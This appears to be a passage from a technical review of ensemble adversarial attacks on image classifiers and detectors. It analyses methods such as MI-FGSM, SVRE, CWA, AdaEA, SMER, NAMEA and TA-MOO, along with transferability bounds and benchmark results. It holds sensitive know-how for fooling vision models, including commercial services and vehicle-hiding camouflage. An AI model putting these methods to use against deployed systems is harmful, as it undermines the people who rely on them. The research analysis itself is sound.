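The finding most relevant to complex loss surfaces comes from Chuan Liu and colleagues, who ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 surrogates and measured the length of the ensemble gradient at the resulting image. It shrank towards zero as they added models, but not when they used CWA. They reported that conflict between the surrogates' gradients eventually stops the optimisation completely, and conjectured that this conflict arises because the gradients of ordinarily trained models point in random directions. For large ensembles they recommended SVRE or CWA, the only attacks in their comparison that produced a clean logarithmic trend. Yet MI-FGSM also improved as the ensemble grew, which it could not have done if the optimisation had stopped completely.

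Some cancellation is unavoidable, and the earlier calculation for four perpendicular gradients extends to any number of gradients and any degree of agreement. Suppose $T$ surrogates have gradients $u_1, \dots, u_T$, each of length 1, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair. Their sum $s$ has squared length

$$\|s\|_2^2 = T + T(T-1)c$$

because each gradient contributes 1 and each of the $T(T-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $c$. The dot product of any one gradient with the sum is $u_i \cdot s = 1+(T-1)c$. To first order, a step of length 1 along $s$ therefore improves each surrogate's loss by

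$$\frac{u_i\cdot s}{\|s\|_2} = \frac{1+(T-1)c}{\sqrt{T\,(1+(T-1)c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)c}{T}}$$

A step of length 1 along the surrogate's own gradient would improve it by 1, so this is the fraction of the possible gain that remains for each surrogate. The average gradient has the same length, $\|s\|_2/T$. With 64 surrogates, the fraction is 0.125 at $c=0$ and 0.34 at $c=0.1$.

Now add a held-out model whose gradient also has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with every surrogate's. The same step improves its loss by

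$$\frac{Tc}{\|s\|_2} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{1+(T-1)c}}$$

The table gives both fractions for $c=0.02$, which is within the range that Yanpei Liu's group measured between pairs of networks, and for $c=0.1$.

| Surrogates | Each surrogate, c = 0 | Each surrogate, c = 0.02 | Held-out model, c = 0.02 | Each surrogate, c = 0.1 | Held-out model, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 |
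| 4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

As the ensemble grows, the gain from a step shrinks on each surrogate and grows on the held-out model, until both reach $\sqrt{c}$. Averaging cancels the part of each gradient that is specific to one surrogate, which would not have transferred anyway, so transfer can improve even as the average gradient shrinks. The benefit tails off once $T$ is well above $1/c$, which is another reason for the logarithmic law to end. The calculation is only first-order and assumes steps of fixed Euclidean length. A sign step would give somewhat different fractions.

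It also assumes that the held-out model agrees with the surrogates as much as they agree with one another. If the surrogates share something that the held-out model lacks, such as ordinary training, a higher cosine between the surrogates makes the ensemble easier to fool without improving transfer.

Other researchers are divided over whether cancellation helps or harms. *SEGA* (2025), an attack on models that rate image quality, averages gradients over several models to reduce the noise in each one. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) blames cancellation for a failure. TACO, an ensemble attack on object detectors, transferred worse with a set of very dissimilar surrogates than HTCA, an attack that used only one. The paper infers cancellation from this result, but TACO and HTCA are different methods, so a poor choice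 of surrogates or a weaker attack could also explain it.

### Whether a short gradient stops MI-FGSM

Because MI-FGSM normalises each gradient and steps by sign, multiplying the ensemble gradient by any positive constant leaves every step unchanged. A short gradient can stop the attack only if it is exactly zero, or so small that rounding errors determine its signs. Disagreement between surrogates can, however, make the direction less effective against each one, as in the table, or so unstable that pixels move back and forth.

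SVRE gives another reason to doubt that length is the problem. Each inner loop starts at the current image, where the correction replaces the chosen surrogate's gradient with the ensemble average. Its first step therefore uses the same kind of averaged gradient that supposedly stops MI-FGSM, yet SVRE takes a sign step along it, continues, and produces the clean trend.

Random directions also do not explain an average gradient of zero, because the average of thirty perpendicular gradients of equal length is still 18% as long as each one. To cancel completely, the gradients must oppose one another slightly on balance, with an average cosine of about −0.03 between pairs. This happens at an optimum of the averaged loss inside the budget, where no small change improves the average although the surrogates' individual gradients still point in different directions. The attack may then have reached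 a compromise between the surrogates.

A successful attack on the surrogates would also shrink the gradient. In a targeted attack, the derivative of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes once a surrogate gives the target label a probability close to 1, and ten steps are often enough to fool a surrogate. But one surrogate should be easier to fool in ten steps than 30 together, so this effect should be strongest in the smallest ensembles, which is the opposite of the reported trend. It may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

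Plotting the length of the ensemble gradient cannot separate these explanations. A better measurement would record every surrogate's gradient $g_i$ and its probability for the target label at each step, and compute the ratio

$$A = \frac{\big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_i g_i\big\|_2}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|g_i\|_2}$$

$A$ is 1 when all the gradients point the same way, $1/\sqrt{T}$ when they are perpendicular and equally long, and 0 when they cancel completely. Its value at the original image matters most, because the attack has not yet fooled any surrogate or reached an optimum. If random directions are the cause, $A$ will already be close to $1/\sqrt{T}$ at that image. If the surrogates are being fooled, the individual gradients will shorten as their target probabilities approach 1, and $A$ need not fall. If the attack has reached a compromise, the individual gradients will stay long while $A$ drops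 from step to step.

That would still leave open whether MI-FGSM had stopped too early. An experimenter could test this by running CWA from MI-FGSM's final image, under the same budget, and tracking the average loss on the surrogates. A large further drop would show that MI-FGSM had stopped too early. If the loss barely changed but transfer improved, CWA's advantage would come from finding images that transfer better, not from escaping stagnation.

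CWA's scaling of each surrogate's gradient may have helped it succeed with six surrogates, and it may matter here too. If 64 gradients are perpendicular and one is ten times as long as each of the others, their sum has a cosine of 0.78 with the long one and 0.08 with each of the others, so the attack mostly follows one surrogate's gradient. Adding a model might then change the result a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the length of its gradient, and MI-FGSM's trend would look uneven even without unusual conflict among the surrogates.

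## A theory of ensemble transfer tested on 54 small networks

The theorems behind the scaling experiment assume that the surrogates are drawn independently and that the attack finds the best possible image for them. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the first assumption but keeps the second. Like Chen's group, Yao and colleagues build on an analogy between surrogates and training examples. Their conference slides match more surrogates with more data, and diverse surrogates with independent data.

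### Transferability error

Let $L_P(x)$ be the expected loss of an altered image $x$ over the whole class of models, and $L_E(x)$ its average loss on the $N$ surrogates. The most transferable image, $x^*$, has the highest $L_P$ of any image within the budget. If the attack produces $\hat x$, its transferability error is

$$TE(\hat x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat x)$$

The transferability error is never negative, and it is zero when no permitted image has a higher expected loss. An attack can have a small error and still fool no model, as every attack does when the models classify every permitted image correctly with low loss.

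Yao's group split the expected loss into two parts. Take two classes labelled 1 and −1, a model output $f(x)$ and the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average output over the class of models. Write each model's error as

$$f(x) - y = \big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)$$

Then square both sides and average over the models. The cross term disappears because the first bracket averages to zero, which leaves

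$$L_P(x) = \underbrace{(\bar f(x)-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var} f(x)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The transferability error is therefore $L_P(x^*)$ minus the vulnerability and the diversity of the image found. The same split holds for the average over any finite set of models. Here it is for three models when the true label is 1, so that a negative output is wrong:

| Outputs of the three models | Average loss | Vulnerability | Diversity | Models fooled |
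|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1 |
| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 | 3 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.64 and 1.96, which average 0.88. The mean output is 0.2, so the vulnerability is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and the variance is the remaining 0.24.

Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. Their decomposition is correct, but it gives little support to choosing diverse surrogates. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible loss is in the last row, where the models agree completely. The second row has a higher average loss than the third, and so a lower transferability error, but it fools one model instead of three. Diversity in this sense raises the loss, but can do so by concentrating it on one model.

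The variance is also a property of the whole class of models, so choosing different surrogates can change it only by producing a different image. If we treat the choice of surrogates as redefining the class, $L_P(x^*)$ changes as well, and errors from different ensembles are no longer on a common scale.

An appendix extends the split to a loss based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single correct class, this loss equals cross-entropy, and the combined prediction is the normalised geometric mean of the models' probabilities, which is what averaging their logits produces. This gives an exact relation between two of the fusion rules. The average of the surrogates' losses equals the loss of their averaged logits plus a term for disagreement. For the earlier models A and B, which gave the true class probabilities of 0.99 and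 0.30, the sum is $0.607 = 0.143 + 0.464$, so disagreement makes up about three quarters of the averaged loss. An attacker who averages losses can therefore increase the objective by making the surrogates disagree more, while averaging logits leaves out the disagreement term.

### What the upper bound contains

The attacker cannot compute $L_P$, so Yao's group first show that the transferability error is at most twice the largest difference between $L_P$ and $L_E$. They then bound that difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of surrogates,

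$$TE(\hat x) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

The error is at most a complexity term plus a term that grows as the surrogates become more dependent on one another and shrinks as their number increases. Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

The complexity $\mathcal{R}_N$ comes from an imaginary game. Toss a coin for each surrogate, then look for one image with high loss on the surrogates that came up heads and low loss on those that came up tails:

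$$\mathcal{R}_N = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_x \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i\, \ell(f_i(x),y)\right], \qquad \sigma_i = \pm 1$$

If some image fits almost any pattern of heads and tails, an attack can easily fit the peculiarities of its surrogates. For fully connected networks with $l$ layers, the group prove that

$$\mathcal{R}_N \le \frac{(\sqrt{2l\ln 2}+1)\,B\,T}{\sqrt N}$$

where $B$ caps the length of the image vector and $T$ multiplies together the largest weight norm found in each layer. Smaller weights and more surrogates both lower this limit.

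The last quantity, $H_\alpha$, is the Hellinger integral, which compares the joint distribution of the surrogates with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It equals 1 when they are independent and grows as they become more dependent. Allowing for dependence is the theory's main technical advance.

The bound is too large to be useful. With independent surrogates, $\alpha = 2$ and 95% confidence, its second term is about $\beta\sqrt{170/N}$. For 18 surrogates that is $3.1\beta$, but the error can never exceed $\beta$. Even if the complexity term were zero, the bound would be informative only with more than 170 surrogates.

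Dependence makes matters far worse. In the group's own worked example, part of the ensemble is fixed and the rest random, and the bound depends on the number of possible settings of a model's parameters. For networks with a million 32-bit parameters and just one fixed model, it would take about 400 million surrogates to bring the second term down to $\beta$. If the fixed part is a constant share of the ensemble, the term never vanishes. (The group note that the true value may be smaller than their estimate.)

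The bound is loose, and it also doesn't settle whether diversity among the surrogates helps. Take two surrogates whose losses range from 0 to 1. If they are identical, $\mathcal{R}_N$ is 0.25, because the signed average of their losses can exceed zero only when both coin tosses come up heads. If each combination of high and low losses occurs for some image, $\mathcal{R}_N$ is 0.5. Surrogates that are more independent lower the second term, but surrogates that respond differently to the same images can raise the first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between complexity and diversity, but they attribute it to simple surrogates having less room to differ.

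### The 54 networks

For the main experiments, the group used six small architectures: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or fully connected networks) with one to three hidden layers, and convolutional networks (CNNs) with one to three convolutional layers. They trained each architecture with three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for a total of 54 combinations. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The target model for each dataset was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

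The first set of runs tracked MI-FGSM over 20 steps. The success rate and the loss rose steadily on all three datasets. The variance rose and then fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it kept rising for MLPs, but for CNNs it rose only under strong weight decay and fell under weak decay.

The size of the variance matters more than its direction, because the variance was only about a tenth of the loss. Doubling it without changing the average prediction would have raised the loss by only about 10%. Yao's group accept that vulnerability accounts for most of the result.

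In the second set, they enlarged the ensemble step by step to 18 surrogates. The success rate against the ResNet-18 rose with the number of surrogates on every dataset. The variance also rose on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it sometimes fell on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability, so doubling it would have changed the loss by about 1%.

These results support using more surrogates, but only weakly support choosing diverse ones. The researchers added MLPs first and CNNs afterwards, so the number of models and the mix of architectures changed together. The CNNs were also more similar to the target, since a ResNet is a convolutional network. A cleaner test would keep the number of models fixed and compare, say, nine similar CNNs with nine dissimilar ones.

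Diversity may still help in a way that the variance does not measure. The decomposition measures disagreement between the models' outputs on one finished image, while the upper bound is smaller when the models' parameters are more independent. Two independently trained networks can give the same wrong answer, and then the output variance is zero even though the second network was a useful check on the first. The small measured variance is therefore evidence against output disagreement as an important cause of transfer, but it is little evidence about whether independent parameters help.

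### Simpler surrogates, and the ImageNet appendix

The advice to use simpler surrogates got a more direct test. Yao and colleagues capped the length of each weight vector and measured classification accuracy under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. These are averages of their figures over the three depths of each type of network:

| Cap on weights | Fully connected | Convolutional |
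|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 67.2% | 97.5% |
| 1.0 | 58.9% | 96.8% |
| 5.0 | 62.8% | 98.1% |

The attack was strongest at a moderate cap. The bound on $\mathcal{R}_N$ favours the smallest weights, but networks with a cap of 0.1 probably underfit their training data, and an image that fools a poor classifier may not fool a good one. The bound doesn't account for this because it compares an image only with the best image for the same class of models. Almost all of the effect was in the fully connected networks, while the convolutional ones stayed within 1.5 points of one another at every cap.

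The ImageNet appendix also concerns complexity and does not vary diversity. The group fine-tuned three surrogates (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer, a transformer with convolutional parts) using a loss that encourages most class probabilities to be exactly zero. This reduced the overall norm of the weights by 11% in VGG-16, 21% in Visformer and 1% in Inception-v3. They then attacked eight models with the original and the fine-tuned surrogates. Three of the eight were the surrogates' own architectures, so the fair comparison is the average over the other five:

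| Attack | Original surrogates | Fine-tuned surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| SVRE | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| SIA (transforms parts of the image) | 91.9% | 93.2% |

The gains are between 1.3 and 1.9 points. Results improve in 14 of the 15 pairings of attack and held-out model, but the cause is uncertain, because fine-tuning changes a network in many ways besides shrinking its weights. A suitable control would be to fine-tune the same surrogates for the same time with the ordinary loss. In their slides, Yao and colleagues label the small collections "validation" and ImageNet "exploration", which seems about right.

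That table also has a result unrelated to complexity, which is that SVRE did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on average and worse on four of the five held-out models. Yet SVRE had beaten plain averaging in every pairing when all the surrogates were convolutional networks.

### When the attack misses the maximum

The first step of the bound assumes that $\hat x$ maximises the average loss on the surrogates. The group's runs may not have met this assumption, because a loss that keeps rising from step to step has not reached its maximum.

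It is easy to remove the assumption, although Yao's paper does not do so. The following inequality is an addition to their theory. Let $G$ be the largest generalisation gap at any permitted image, and $\Delta$ the optimisation gap:

$$G = \sup_x |L_P(x) - L_E(x)|, \qquad \Delta = \max_x L_E(x) - L_E(\hat x)$$

Adding and subtracting the surrogate losses of $x^*$ and $\hat x$ gives an exact identity:

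$$TE(\hat x) = \big[L_P(x^*)-L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*)-L_E(\hat x)\big] + \big[L_E(\hat x)-L_P(\hat x)\big]$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $G$. The original proof drops the middle one, because no image can beat a true maximiser on the surrogates. Without that assumption, the middle bracket is still at most $\Delta$, since $L_E(x^*)$ cannot exceed the maximum of $L_E$. Therefore

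$$TE(\hat x) \le 2G + \Delta$$

Suppose an attacker has four ResNets, with $G = 0.50$ and $\Delta = 0.10$. The error is then at most 1.10. Replacing two of them with unrelated networks might make the ensemble more representative and lower $G$ to 0.35. If the search works as well as before, $\Delta$ stays at 0.10 and the limit falls to 0.80. But dissimilar surrogates tend to have conflicting gradients, which can raise $\Delta$. If it rises to 0.50, the limit becomes 1.20. A reduction in $G$ lowers the limit only if $\Delta$ rises by less than twice that reduction. The actual error can be well below the limit, so this explains how diversity could do harm but doesn't prove that it does in any particular attack.

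Closing the optimisation gap does not always improve transfer either. The middle bracket is positive only while the attack's image $\hat x$ has a lower loss on the surrogates than the most transferable image $x^*$. Once $\hat x$ has the higher loss, raising it further may exploit peculiarities of the surrogates that other models lack. I-FGSM's overfitting is consistent with this.

An attack on a diverse ensemble may end with a lower loss because no permitted image fools all the members, even if the optimisation gap is no wider. Running the attack for longer or from several starting points can reveal a gap, but cannot prove that there is none.

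### Two kinds of advice about diversity

Researchers appear to disagree about whether diversity helps, and Yao and colleagues list papers on both sides. SVRE and AdaEA, an attack that reweights its surrogates and filters out conflicting gradients, are designed to reduce differences between models. Ghost Networks is designed to increase those differences, and makes many surrogates from one model by randomly altering its internal connections. Wang and colleagues find that attacks using ensembles made from a single model tend to do worse than other ensemble attacks, and attribute this to the ensembles' limited diversity.

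In light of the two-gap inequality, much of this disagreement seems to be about two separate decisions. An attacker can choose dissimilar surrogates to reduce $G$, then limit $\Delta$ with an optimiser that handles their conflicting gradients. The second step may be difficult. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* that the gradients of very different architectures diverge so much that it is hard to reduce their variance and still make the best use of each model.

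An experiment in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* suggests that a larger pool of surrogates can improve transfer even when it makes the search noisier. Ten steps of MI-FGSM with the same four surrogates throughout succeeded 72.6% of the time, averaged over eight targets. Drawing four surrogates at random from a pool of 20 at every step raised this to 88.4% with the same number of gradients, and using all 20 at every step reached 93.2% with five times as many. Over ten steps, the random draws would use about 18 different models. They may have fallen 4.8 points short of the full pool because their gradients were noisier, though the experiment did not measure the optimisation gap. As in Yao's runs, the number of models and their diversity rose together.

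The two-gap inequality still assumes that the target comes from the same class of models as the surrogates. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target differ too much in architecture and training for this assumption to hold. Their bound combines the loss on the surrogates, the sharpness of the loss surface around the image, and a penalty for the difference between the two classes of models. They use diverse surrogates mainly to reduce this penalty.

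The same correction applies to the two-gap inequality, where the limit becomes $2G + 2S + \Delta$. Here $S$ is the largest difference, at any permitted image, between the expected loss over the surrogates' class and over the target's class. Adding more surrogates of the same kind can shrink $G$ but doesn't change $S$. This is consistent with the failure of larger ensembles of ordinary networks against the RobustBench models.

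## Ensembles that mix convolutional networks and transformers

Adding surrogates with one type of architecture does little to help adversarial examples transfer to a target with another type. An attacker who expects both convolutional networks and transformers as targets can include both among the surrogates, but must then search a loss surface built from models that may have little in common.

Zou and colleagues measured how much the mix of architectures affects the attack's success rate. They ran I-FGSM with perturbations of up to 8/255 against eight convolutional networks and nine transformers, some of which have convolutional parts. The table gives average success rates for two ways of combining the surrogates, AdaEA and the group's own NAMEA.

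| Surrogates | AdaEA, on transformers | NAMEA, on transformers | NAMEA, on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 11.3% | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| Three convolutional, one transformer | 25.1% | 34.3% | 54.1% |
| Two of each | 30.8% | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| One convolutional, three transformers | 38.7% | 52.1% | 48.4% |
| Transformers only | 36.9% | 41.1% | 26.6% |

The three mixed ensembles each had four surrogates, so size does not explain the differences between them. Each time a transformer replaced a convolutional network, NAMEA became more successful against transformers and slightly less successful against convolutional networks. In the last swap, Swin-T replaced Inception-v3, and most of the gain against transformers came from one target, Swin-T's larger relative Swin-B. Success against Swin-B rose from 21.8% to 56.1%, while the average over the other eight transformers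 rose by about two percentage points.

In the results from Zou's group, an ensemble of transformers alone scored 41.1% against one kind of target and 26.6% against the other. These figures do not support the group's statement that such an ensemble does about equally well against both, although the gap is about half as wide as the one for convolutional surrogates.

### Filtering out disagreement or keeping it

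AdaEA, published in 2023, was designed for transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. During the attack, it adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets according to how much that surrogate contributes to the adversarial effect. It also filters the combined gradient to remove components on which the surrogates conflict.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-1,2)$ have opposite signs at the first pixel and the same sign at the second. A filter that removed every component with conflicting signs would leave only the second pixel to change. To first order, a unit step would then raise the losses by 1 and 2, whereas a step along the sign of the plain average gradient raises them by 4 and 1. The filter doubles the second model's gain but cuts the first model's from 4 to 1, so the smaller gain stays at 1 and the total falls from 5 to 3.

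A filter this strict would discard too much of the gradient in a larger ensemble. If four gradients had unrelated signs, all four would agree on only one pixel value in eight. Any practical filter has to tolerate some disagreement, and Zou's group argue that AdaEA still discards too much of what makes the surrogates different.

SMER, the attack introduced in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), keeps those differences. It draws surrogates at random, perturbs the image with each one individually, and adjusts their weights by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). Unlike SVRE, SMER does not correct each surrogate's gradient towards the average, which Zou's group think makes its direction less accurate. *ViT EnsembleAttack* (2025) points out that AdaEA and SMER both start from a fixed set of surrogates and change only how the attack combines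 them.

### How NAMEA uses the ignored parts of an image

NAMEA, from November 2025, is designed to get more information out of each surrogate. Zou's group started with Grad-CAM maps of the image regions that matter most to a network's prediction. Grad-CAM weights each of a layer's feature maps by how strongly the true class's logit responds to it, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Similar architectures had similar maps, but convolutional networks and transformers often relied on different parts of the same photograph, so the regions one kind of network ignores might be ones the other uses.

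At each of its ten outer steps, NAMEA makes two copies of the current image and moves each one 16 times, drawing a surrogate at random for each move. The first copy follows the surrogate's ordinary gradient. On the second, NAMEA replaces the surrogate's attention area with random noise before computing the gradient, so the surrogate has to classify the image from the parts it normally neglects. The attack then merges the final gradients from the two copies:

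$$g = g_{\text{attention}} + (1-M)\odot g_{\text{non-attention}}$$

Here $M$ is 1 inside the attention area and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask stops the second gradient from interfering where the first is likely to be most informative. NAMEA also rescales gradients inside the surrogates, strengthening the middle layers of convolutional networks and shrinking weak channels in transformers. This rescaling added about 2 points. Removing the non-attention gradient caused a drop of 9.2 points, and removing the attention gradient caused a drop of 7.4.

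As published, the formula uses only the last gradient from each sequence of moves. Each outer step would then depend on a single surrogate's gradient, computed at an image that could already have moved 12 levels, or 8 after clipping. Looking ahead may therefore explain part of NAMEA's success, as it may for SVRE.

### Do the gradients really conflict?

To support the idea behind NAMEA, Zou's group masked ResNet-18's attention area in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for other convolutional networks and by less than 10% for transformers. This fits the claim that transformers rely on other regions, but transformers could also cope better with missing parts of an image. Masking a transformer's attention area and testing convolutional networks would help distinguish these explanations.

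The experiment also measures attention, although the group attributes poor transfer to the gradients of different architectures pointing in very different directions. They report no cosines between gradients. Models that attend to different areas do not necessarily have conflicting gradients, and might even be easier to fool together. Suppose one model's gradient were nonzero only in the left half of an image and the other's only in the right half. The gradients would be perpendicular, but a sign step along their sum would change each half just as a step along that half's nonzero gradient would. With a cap on the change to each pixel, attacking both models together would therefore not weaken the attack on either. Gradients conflict only where they overlap and have opposite signs. Real gradients do overlap, but attention maps cannot show how often their signs differ.

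NAMEA's results do not depend on this explanation. NAMEA did better than a version that used the same number of copies but replaced the masked copy with a randomly transformed one. Masking the attention area also worked better than masking the ignored area or a random patch. This masking therefore seems useful, whether it resolves a conflict or spreads the perturbation over more of the image.

### What the 15.0 and 9.6 per cent mean

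The surrogates in the main comparison were two small transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T), ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. The table shows success rates averaged over the same nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. DI-MI-FGSM is MI-FGSM, except that the image is randomly resized and padded before each gradient is computed. CSA adds seven saved training stages of each surrogate, for a total of 28 models.

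| Attack | MI-FGSM, transformers | MI-FGSM, convolutional | DI-MI-FGSM, transformers | DI-MI-FGSM, convolutional | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 39.3% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 0.03 |
| SVRE | 37.1% | 51.5% | 55.8% | 70.4% | 0.21 |
| AdaEA | 44.3% | 50.9% | 54.8% | 63.9% | 0.10 |
| CWA | 40.3% | 44.3% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.05 |
| SMER | 48.4% | 54.3% | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.70 |
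| CSA | 50.5% | 55.0% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 0.51, plus training |
| NAMEA | 58.7% | 63.2% | 77.5% | 83.7% | 0.91 |

Zou's group claim that NAMEA outperforms AdaEA by an average of 15.0% and SMER by 9.6%. These are percentage points, and the relative improvements would be about 33% and 17%. Averaging the published results over both kinds of target and three base attacks (the two in the table and I-FGSM) gives NAMEA a lead of about 15.8 points over AdaEA and 9.4 over SMER. For AdaEA's MI-FGSM average on convolutional networks, this calculation uses 50.9%, the mean of the individual results, instead of the 47.6% printed in the paper.

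The lead over SMER shrinks as the base attack improves, from about 13 points with I-FGSM to just under 10 with MI-FGSM and just over 5 with DI-MI-FGSM. AdaEA's lead over plain averaging shrinks similarly, from 14.0 points on convolutional networks with I-FGSM to 0.4 with DI-MI-FGSM. Against six additional models, including several adversarially trained ones, AdaEA with DI-MI-FGSM did worse than plain averaging (56.6% versus 59.1%).

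NAMEA was also ahead on three commercial image-recognition services, but its lead over SMER was only 3 to 5 points, which is within sampling error for 100 images per attack.

### Putting the weight on models that still resist

Weights can also respond to what the attack has already achieved. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat each surrogate's loss as a separate objective. They began with a standard method that chooses the weights $w_i$ to make the combined gradient as short as possible:

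$$\min_w \Big\|\sum_i w_i g_i\Big\|_2^2, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The shortest combination of the gradients points in a direction that raises every loss, unless that combination is zero. For the gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, the weights are about 0.35 and 0.65. To first order, a step of length 1 in this direction raises both losses by 1.70, while a step of the same length along the plain average raises the first by 2.50 and the second by 1.11.

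The method works poorly when one gradient is much shorter than the others, because it can make the weighted sum short by putting most of the weight on that gradient. Bui's group saw this with four adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. EfficientNet's gradients were about a seventh as long as ResNet-18's, and EfficientNet received 53% of the weight. The attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images and GoogLeNet on 37%. It fooled all four networks at once on 25.2%, compared with 28.2% for uniform weights.

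Their remedy, TA-MOO, adds a penalty that shifts weight away from surrogates the image already fools. If $F$ is the set of fooled models and $U$ the set of $u$ models that still classify the image correctly, the penalty is proportional to

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{i\in F} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{u}\Big(1-\sum_{i\in U} w_i\Big)^2$$

When two of four models are fooled, uniform weights give a penalty of 0.25. Giving the two fooled models a weight of 0 and the other two 0.5 each brings the penalty to zero. With models A and B, averaged cross-entropy instead put most of the weight on the model that was already fooled.

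TA-MOO fooled all four networks on 38.0% of images, nearly ten points more than uniform weighting. Its average success on individual networks was only 2.8 points higher, so the gain came mostly from fooling the networks on the same images. Bui's group also tried three methods from multi-task learning, two of which, PCGrad and CAGrad, directly address conflicting gradients. These fooled all four networks on between 28.3% and 30.2% of images. In this experiment, knowing which networks were already fooled helped far more than reconciling their gradients.

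Part of TA-MOO's advantage seems to come from the weakness of averaged cross-entropy. With a loss based on the difference between logits, its lead over uniform weighting fell from 9.8 points to 4.3.

They then made examples on three surrogates, ResNet-18, MobileNet and EfficientNet, and tested them on seven other ensembles, counting a success only when an example fooled every member. Uniform weighting did worst on six of the seven and second best on the other. But every target ensemble contained at least one surrogate, and an example had to fool the shared members to succeed. A better search on the surrogates would therefore raise these rates even if transfer did not improve. TA-MOO's lead over uniform weighting was 0.1, 1.5 and 1.7 points on the three targets with only one shared member, and 5.2 points on a target that contained all three surrogates and one other network. The results are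 good evidence of a narrower optimisation gap but much weaker evidence of better transfer. All the networks were convolutional, so the results do not show how the method would handle an ensemble that includes transformers.

### Choosing surrogates by gradient similarity

An attacker could choose surrogates that disagree by the right amount instead of repairing disagreement during the attack. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, do this for camouflage textures meant to hide vehicles from object detectors. They compute the average cosine between the gradients of each pair of candidate detectors, then select a diverse ensemble one model at a time. They argue for an intermediate range of similarity, because surrogates with closely aligned gradients add little information and those with strongly opposed gradients pull the texture in incompatible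 directions.

The idea is sensible, but a detector's gradient can have a low cosine with the others either because the detector relies on different features or because the gradient is mostly noise. Selecting for dissimilarity alone could therefore favour poor surrogates. For image classifiers, raw cosines may also be too close together to be useful, since Yanpei Liu's group found that every pair of networks had a cosine close to zero. Averaging each gradient over noisy copies of the image would remove some of the noise and might make real differences easier to see.

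### The same attacks in an independent benchmark

NAMEA does not appear in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but most competing methods do. The benchmark used a budget of 16/255 and four convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), usually with MI-FGSM as the base attack. Its published averages cover 13 models, including those four. The fourth column below gives averages recalculated over the other nine (four transformers and five defences). The first row shows the result for a single surrogate.

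| Attack | ViT | Swin | Four transformers | Nine other models | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ResNet-50 only | 14.5% | 28.1% | 22.8% | 27.7% | 38.3% |
| Plain averaging | 32.2% | 65.3% | 54.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| AdaEA | 32.1% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% | 67.1% |
| SMER | 33.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| SVRE | 31.5% | 67.4% | 54.2% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| CWA | 23.9% | 49.9% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 59.7% |
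| MBA | 53.7% | 82.1% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 55.9% | 44.6% | 44.4% | 58.8% |
| Ghost Networks | 18.2% | 9.9% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 43.9% |

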